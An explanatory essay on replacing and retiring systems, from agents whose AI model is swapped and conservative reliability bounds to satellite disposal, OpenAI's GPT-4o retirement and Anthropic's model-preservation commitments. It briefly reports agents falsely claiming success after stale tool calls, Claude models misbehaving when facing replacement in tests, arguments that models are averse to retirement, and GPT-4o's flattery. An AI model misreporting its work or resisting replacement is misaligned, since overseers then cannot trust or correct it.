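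The same problem arises when a new model replaces the old one in an AI agent. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop: it takes an action, observes the result and uses that to choose its next action. Suppose the new model would choose the same action as the old one 98% of the time, and a task takes 50 steps. If the disagreements are independent, the two models would agree throughout only 36% of tasks. In the other 64%, everything after the first disagreement follows from the old model's choice, so operators cannot tell from the old model's log how the new one would have finished.

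When the old and new systems disagree, a person can judge which action was better, but only one of the actions was taken, so the person has to guess what the other would have led to. The operator can learn more by giving each system its own copy of the task in a sandbox, but a sandbox cannot reproduce how customers or other drivers would respond. To find that out, the operator has to let the new system do some real work, preferably a small random share of the tasks, and compare its results with the old system's.

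### How much of the old record carries over

Before any of those results arrive, the operator may have only the old system's record and a belief that the new system is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much confidence in the new system these justify. One of their examples is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It acts only on demand, so they measure its reliability as the chance of failure on each demand.

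One way to assess a replacement system is a form of conservative Bayesian inference. It assumes that both systems do the same job under the same conditions, that failures on different demands are independent, and that the new system has not failed in testing. The assessor states how good the old system probably is and how confident they are that the new one is no worse. The method then gives the highest expected chance of failure for the new system that fits those statements.

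Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the new system fails as often as the old one and a 10% chance that it fails every time. Its expected chance of failure on each demand is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%, which is roughly a hundred times the old system's rate.

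The assessor may also doubt the old system's record. If a is the probability that the old system fails more often than the stated rate p, and c is the confidence that the new one is no worse, then before any testing

worst-case chance of failure = 1 − (c − a)(1 − p)

provided c is larger than a. If it is not, the worst case is certain failure, and nothing carries over. The table shows what happens when the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands.

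| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Worst case before testing | After 10 successful demands | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.100% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.14% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

Ten successes make a large difference because they rule out a system that always fails. But the worst case never drops below 0.1%, however long testing continues. The assessor has claimed only that the old system fails on at most 0.1% of demands and that the new one is no worse, so both could fail at exactly that rate.

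To make a stronger claim, the assessor needs some reason to think the old system was much better than that. If the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults, and is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, 10,000 successful demands lower the worst case to 0.0037%.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the old system's likely failure rates as a starting point for the new one, then updating them with test results, is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about 0.1%. After 100,000 successful demands, this method gives the new system a rate of about 0.0009%, while the worst case is 0.0026%, about three times as high.

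The shortcut fails because a small improvement can make a bad system harder to detect in testing. If the old system was bad, an equally bad replacement would probably fail during testing, but a slightly better one might pass every test and still fail in service more often than the assessor expects.

Confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one has to come from evidence. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) compares several kinds. Better development methods usually produce better systems, but the new system may be an exception. Fixing a known defect usually helps, but the repair can introduce a new one. Adding an independent safety monitor to the old system supports a stronger claim, because the new system should then fail dangerously only where the old one would have. GOES-18 was partly a repair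 of a known defect, and its stripes show why some doubt should remain.

### When the replacement is a newer AI model

Companies often replace the model inside a working agent while keeping its instructions, tools and stored notes. The 2020 assumptions fit this case badly because a new model rarely differs from the old one by only a single fixed fault, and people may have spent months adjusting the instructions to suit the old model's behavior.

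The replacement also has to be "no worse" at the operator's own work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a benchmark score cannot establish reliability without a justified link to the tasks a particular user will set. Zhao, who helped develop the 2020 method, wants anyone claiming that a system is reliable to state the version, the users and the conditions.

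Suppose an old model fails on 2% of refund requests and 10% of complaints, and a new one fails on 4% of each. Switching to the new model would lower the overall failure rate from 6% to 4% at a company that handles equal numbers of both, but raise it from 2.8% to 4% at a company that handles 90% refund requests and 10% complaints.

Newer models perform worse on some tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compared successive models' grades with people's, from 0 to 3, for how well a passage answered a search query. The instructions stayed the same across models, and the table gives results for the simpler of two sets.

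| Update | Grades that matched people's, 2019 data | Grades that went from right to wrong, 2019 and 2020 data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8%, then 35.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1%, then 42.8% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8%, then 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 to 3.8 Flash | 45.0%, then 46.7% | 2.3% |

The figures in the last column are presumably shares of all grades. Yu and colleagues describe them as shares of the old model's correct grades, but overall accuracy fell too much from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini for that to be right. If so, GPT-5 Mini got almost half of the grades wrong that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

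The instructions made a large difference. When the models worked through a fixed list of questions about each passage, GPT-5 Mini matched people's grades 45.1% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 39.0%. GPT-5 Mini's poor result with the simpler instructions may therefore reflect a bad fit between model and instructions more than a loss of ability. Some "wrong" grades may also be reasonable disagreements, since people can differ over whether a passage deserves a 2 or a 3.

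A new version of a system can be more accurate on average and still get things wrong that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examines five updates of small open-weight models, tested on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points, but each updated model failed some questions that its predecessor had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one older model chose the blue whale, which the test counted as correct, and its successor chose the howler monkey.

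They looked for a warning sign of such cases, but found none that worked for every task and update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of three examples, where it raised the score by 1.8 percentage points, or about three of 164 programming problems. In the other two, the correct answers gained from the old model were largely offset by correct answers lost from the new one. The models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so results for the largest models could differ.

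An agent's stored notes also need checking. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed agents' tools without warning. Agents with experience of the task then failed most of the time, while those new to it mostly succeeded. The experienced agents repeated calls that had worked before, then reported success. Because the experiment changed the tools and not the model, it cannot show that a new model will misuse its predecessor's notes, but it is a good reason to test the new model with and without them.

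### Testing the new model

Software teams call a check for lost abilities a regression test. The simplest version gives the old and new models the same tasks and counts how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. If the new model fixes 80 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 50, its score rises by 3 percentage points, but the operator needs to read the 50 it broke. An agent's results can also vary between runs, so the team should run the old model twice to see how many answers change even without a replacement.

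These tests are expensive to run on agents. Ayyad and colleagues found that six full runs of a coding agent, each covering 500 tasks, used 3.44 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). They cut the cost by about 90% by choosing tasks on which the agent's earlier behaviour had been typical, and kept the median error in the estimated success rate below 5%. That is accurate enough to reveal a collapse in performance, but it could easily miss a drop of two percentage points. A sample of typical tasks is also poorly suited to finding rare failures.

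If a team adjusts the new agent until it passes a set of tests, passing those tests becomes weak evidence that the agent is reliable. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) avoids this by keeping some of the old version's tests hidden while software revises the agent for new requirements. The share of hidden tests that the revised agent still passes measures how much of the required old behaviour has survived. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes deliberate changes for testing an agent, such as swapping its model, removing a tool or giving a tool a misleading description. A team can use these changes to find out whether the agent would fail visibly or silently if a supplier later made a similar change.

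Zhao separates tests meant to find faults from tests meant to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Hard and unusual cases are best for finding faults. Estimating the failure rate requires tasks in roughly the proportions users will send, or a statistical correction for the difference. A team replacing a model needs both kinds of test and should not report the score on one as if it came from the other.

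A cautious operator replacing an agent that handles 2,000 refund requests a day might first test the new model on old requests in a sandbox. The new model could then draft decisions on live requests for staff to compare with the old model's. If the drafts are good, it could decide a random 5% of requests below a set value. At 100 requests a day, it would decide 3,000 in 30 days. If none of those decisions contained a serious error, the 3/n rule would put the serious error rate below about 0.1%. That figure would apply only to small refunds, so the operator would need separate evidence before letting the model approve large ones.

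The operator should decide in advance which errors would send the work back to the old model, and should keep the instructions, tools and notes compatible with that model. Switching back also requires the supplier to keep the old model available. It will not recover money the new model has refunded or withdraw messages it has sent, so it makes sense to start with small amounts.

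## Retiring a system for good

After moving a machine's duties elsewhere, an operator still has to decide what to do with it. Restricting it temporarily or keeping it on standby, as happened with GOES-17, leaves other options open. Retirement takes it out of service permanently and includes making it safe afterwards.

### The age-replacement rule

Reliability engineers have a standard way to decide when to replace a machine that wears out. Under the age-replacement rule, which the mathematicians Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan analysed in the 1960s, the operator replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches age T, whichever comes first. The operator chooses T to make the average cost per year as low as possible. If F is the cost of a failure, P the cost of a planned replacement and S(t) the chance that a part survives to age t, then

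cost per year = [F × (1 − S(T)) + P × S(T)] / ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

The numerator is the average cost of ending a part's service, and the integral is the average time a part spends in service. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the same formula for computers in orbit.

Suppose a part's lifetime follows a Weibull distribution, a common model of wear, with a shape of 2 and a scale of 10 years. A shape of 2 means that the risk of failure rises in proportion to age. The probability that the part survives to age t is S(t) = e^(−(t/10)²), and its average life is 8.9 years. In the table, a planned replacement costs 1 and a failure costs 10.

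| Age at planned replacement | Chance that the part fails first | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 1.09 |
| 2 years | 4% | 0.69 |
| **3.4 years** | **11%** | **0.61** |
| 5 years | 22% | 0.65 |
| 8 years | 47% | 0.80 |
| No planned replacement | 100% | 1.13 |

The best replacement age is about 3.4 years, well under half the average life. Waiting until year five adds only 7% to the cost. This leeway is useful because the best age depends on how engineers model wear. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) reports best replacement ages of 45 and 59 years from two models.

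Planned replacement lowers the yearly cost only if a failure costs more than a planned replacement and the risk of failure rises with age. If the part had the same average life but a constant risk of failure, a used part would be as good as a new one. Replacing it at 3.4 years would then raise the yearly cost from 1.13 to 1.37.

The rule suits wear better than software because a program does not wear out. It fails when it meets an input or a situation that exposes a fault. Its failure rate can rise when its surroundings change, but that might happen in its first month or its tenth year. A fresh copy of the same program has the same faults, and a new version is a different system with its own reliability to establish. (Some programs do slow down or crash after running for a long time, but restarting them usually fixes that.)

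Events are better triggers than age for retiring software. The error rate might pass its limit, the supplier might end support, or a better system might become available. Even computer hardware often becomes obsolete before it wears out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* notes that how much computing the hardware does per watt often determines when operators replace it.

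### Satellites and safe disposal

A dead satellite stays in orbit, where it can collide with others or explode. Controllers usually dispose of a satellite in low orbit by lowering it so that it burns up in the atmosphere. They move higher satellites away from the orbits in use. They also passivate satellites, emptying the fuel tanks and batteries so that nothing can explode later. These steps need a working radio link and power, and moving a satellite also needs working thrusters, so an operator who waits for a satellite to break down may be unable to dispose of it.

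Space agencies therefore set a minimum probability that disposal will succeed. NASA's minimum is 90%. Astroscale's *Moving the Space Sustainability Needle* gives the same figure for the US government's 2019 practices. The European Space Agency's current requirements, approved in October 2023, also set 90%, allowing for both breakdowns and external impacts (ESA, 2023). The European minimum for large constellations is 95%, which would still allow 50 failed disposals in a constellation of 1,000 satellites.

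Slides in ESA's *SDM compliance evolution* suggest that the European requirement for successful deorbiting could rise to 95% more generally, using equipment that works independently of the rest of the satellite. ESA aims to publish the next version in 2030. Astroscale, which develops ways to remove debris, points out that the American practices cover only normal operations, so they do not apply if a design flaw leaves a satellite unable to dispose of itself.

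Operators who want to extend a mission have to estimate this probability again. ESA, JAXA and NASA's *Tri-Agency Reliability Engineering Guidance* covers how to do so. NASA's *Tri-Agency Reliability Engineering Post Mission Disposal and Extension Assessment Guidance Addendum* works through the example of a hypothetical satellite that has already spent time in orbit and might stay for another 15 years.

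Repeated short extensions can add up to a large risk, even though updating the estimate is sensible. Suppose the lifetime of a satellite's thrusters follows a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 20 years. At launch, the thrusters have a 90% chance of lasting about 6.5 years. If they still work at year 6, they have a 97% chance of lasting another year, so an extension looks safe.

Now suppose the operator reviews the satellite every year and extends the mission whenever the thrusters have at least a 90% chance of lasting one more year. The thrusters will pass every review up to year 20, and the operator will retire the satellite at year 21. Each extension is reasonable by itself, but by then about two-thirds of such satellites will have lost their thrusters, reducing the chance of a successful disposal from 90% to 33%. A limit on the risk over the whole mission would prevent this.

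### Envisat and the older NOAA satellites

ESA launched the Earth observation satellite Envisat in March 2002 for a planned five years. It worked for ten, until ESA suddenly lost contact with it on 8 April 2012. Controllers could no longer move it or empty its tanks, and the eight-tonne satellite is still in orbit. If ESA had retired it earlier, controllers could have emptied its tanks and otherwise passivated it. That would not have solved the whole problem, because engineers designed Envisat before the modern debris rules and it probably never carried enough fuel to come down quickly.

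In 2025 NOAA retired the last three of its older polar weather satellites while it could still command them. It decommissioned NOAA-18 on 6 June after a transmitter failed permanently. In August, NOAA (2025) said the other two, NOAA-15 and NOAA-19, were far beyond their design lives and had entered a "twilight phase" in which failures were increasingly likely. It planned to decommission them on 12 and 19 August.

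NOAA-19 then developed a fault. NOAA reports that controllers decommissioned it as an emergency on 13 August, six days before its planned date. NOAA-15 followed on 19 August, a week late. The satellites remain in orbit, but controllers have made them as inert as they could. An operator who schedules retirement for the last possible month leaves no margin for a fault like NOAA-19's.

### The case for extending a mission

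NOAA-15 also shows why operators are reluctant to retire a working satellite. It was designed to last two years and made observations for 27, according to *Goodnight, NOAA-15* by CIMSS, a satellite research institute at the University of Wisconsin. If NOAA had retired it on schedule, the agency would have lost 25 years of data from a satellite it had already paid to build and launch. A design life is often a cautious minimum, which makes it a poor predictor of when a machine will fail.

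Late in a mission, each extra year tends to bring less benefit and more risk than the one before. CIMSS says, for example, that NOAA-15's instruments had degraded in recent years and its data had become less useful to forecasters.

How long to keep a system running past its planned life depends partly on the harm a failure could cause. Ingenuity, the Mars helicopter, flew far more often than NASA had planned, and its final crash harmed nobody. NASA had little reason to stop flying it while it still worked. A satellite that fails in a busy orbit, however, can endanger other satellites for decades.

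The other satellites' owners bear much of that harm, so an operator who counts only its own losses will retire a satellite too late. In the Weibull example, a failure cost 10 times as much as a planned replacement, and the best replacement age was 3.4 years. If four-fifths of the failure cost fell on others, a failure would cost the operator only twice as much as a planned replacement, and the operator would choose a replacement age of about 10.9 years. About 70% of the parts would fail before reaching that age.

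### OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o

Unlike a spacecraft's thrusters, an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not wear out, so a company can store them and put the model back into service later. Companies retire models mainly because running many at once is expensive and newer ones are usually better, though some users may still prefer the old one.

GPT-4o was for a time the main model in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it within days and retired it again six months later.

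| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. |
| 8 August | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it would return for subscribers to the Plus plan. |
| 12 August | Altman announced its return for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT. |
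| 13 February | GPT-4o left ChatGPT but stayed available to developers. |
| 14 October | OpenAI gave developers notice that the last two versions would end. |
| 14 January 2027 | Planned end of those versions. |

The developer Willison (2025) noted that the first withdrawal came with no notice period. Sam Altman later admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the GPT-5 launch (Roytburg, 2025). He also said that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

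OpenAI (2026) said it withdrew GPT-4o a second time because it had improved the personality of its newer models, let users adjust how warm those models were, and wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate demand if it counts everyone who used ChatGPT, because OpenAI had not restored GPT-4o for people on the free plan. Even at 0.1%, there would be 100,000 people choosing GPT-4o for every 100 million users.

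The notice was also short. Altman had promised "plenty", but ChatGPT users got 15 days. Developers are getting three months for the last two versions, although OpenAI promises on the same page to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster change. OpenAI does not explain the difference there.

### What users objected to

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from the days around the first withdrawal. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion. About 13% described depending on it for work, and 6% did both. Some people had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their working methods around it. Others objected mainly to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what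 the campaigners cared about but are weak evidence of what other users thought.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. Around 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Users also discussed the notice period and whether the replacements were ready. OpenAI could have addressed some of these objections through better planning, even if it had still retired the model.

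The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a supporter's proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights without its training data or methods. People could then run the model themselves, at no running cost to OpenAI. But OpenAI could not withdraw the weights if somebody later found a serious fault.

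### Attachment and usefulness

Attachment to a system is not evidence that it still does its job better than the alternatives. Someone can miss GPT-4o while getting better answers from its successor. Another user with no attachment to GPT-4o can find that their way of working fails with the new model. The second user has a stronger argument for keeping GPT-4o in service, and can test it with a blind comparison of the two models' work.

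Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two later models, and had a language model score the replies out of 10.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

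The difference in empathy between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini was not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis but more willing to give advice best left to professionals. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. A user could easily prefer GPT-4o even though it was worse at recognising a crisis.

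Users may still have noticed a real change that the test did not detect. The test used GPT-5-mini, which is smaller than the GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Empathy scores were all close to 9, so the scale may have been too coarse to separate the models, and users may have regretted losing a tone or sense of humour that it did not measure. The scripted conversations also left out the creative work that some people had used GPT-4o for.

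Some critics treat the campaign to keep GPT-4o as evidence against the model. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that people resisted the model's retirement because it was so good at pleasing them. This is plausible for some users, since OpenAI had described the model's style as overly flattering. But it is unfair as a general test, because people also campaign to keep things that are good for them, and the test would count every defence of a model as a reason to retire it.

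Users' attachment to a model also matters. If people use a model for company, how it feels to talk to is part of how well it works, and losing it can hurt them whatever the tests show. That is a good reason to give them notice and help with the change, but a weaker reason to keep the model running indefinitely.

### Keeping retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has released or uses heavily itself for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them.

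Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers may want to study old ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, so a gentler process might reduce that risk. Most speculatively, the company thinks models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

Stored weights do not help a customer whose agent depended on a retired model unless the company also runs it. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to the number it offers. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still choose the model and developers can request access, but does not promise the same for other models. Claude Opus 3 also writes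 a newsletter, having expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised the company's first commitments as going beyond anything at other AI companies, but wanted some continued access to old models. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* is more sceptical, and says it is getting harder to tell philosophical caution from marketing. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to AI companies' practice of retiring models, arguing that many older Claude models are strongly averse to it. Newer ones are less averse, which Starlight suspects is an unhealthy adaptation.

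A model's statements about its retirement are weak evidence of what, if anything, it experiences, because its training and the wording of the question both influence them. Anthropic acknowledges that context can bias the interviews. Storing the weights is worthwhile whether or not the model experiences anything, because storage is cheap and lets the company investigate an old fault or reverse a mistaken retirement.

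### Who should set the criteria, and when

The people who run a system know it best, but they should not decide alone when to retire it. They may be proud of it, their jobs may depend on it, and others may bear much of the harm if it is retired too late. A regulator or a safety office outside the team is better placed to set minimum safety conditions, as the space agencies do for disposal. Within those limits, the owner can decide whether the system is still worth its cost. Users should have a say in how much notice they get and which tasks a replacement must handle.

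Operators should agree on the retirement criteria before service begins, partly because some of them affect the design. Most satellites can't be refuelled after launch, so any fuel needed for disposal has to be planned for in advance. *The New NASA Orbital Debris Mitigation Procedural Requirements and Standards* describes NASA's requirement that missions prepare and maintain formal end-of-mission plans. Early criteria also protect against repeated extensions like those in the thruster example, each of which looked safe. Once a system has a long record and people depend on it, operators can always find a reason to keep it for another year.

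An early date also helps customers plan. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest possible retirement date for each model in service, typically a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has an earliest retirement date of 9 November 2027. Notice of the actual date comes later and may be only 60 days. The trial of a new refund agent described earlier includes 30 days of live decisions, which would take up half of that notice period.

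The table gives possible criteria for a satellite and for an AI agent that handles refunds.

| What to settle before service | Satellite | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What ends its service | The chance of successful disposal, measured over the whole mission, is about to fall below 90%. | Serious errors pass a set limit, or the supplier announces the end of the model. |
| Who can approve an extension | A safety office outside the mission team | A manager who does not run the agent |
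| What must still work at the end | Thrusters, power and the radio link | The means to cancel the agent's passwords and scheduled tasks |
| What to keep | Data on its final orbit, for other operators | Records of its decisions, and its instructions in case of a dispute |

Criteria set in advance can turn out to be wrong. For example, a fixed two-year limit would have been a poor one for NOAA-15. The operator should be able to ask for more time, but only with new evidence that the system still works and can still be retired safely. If nobody decides, the system should retire on the agreed date.
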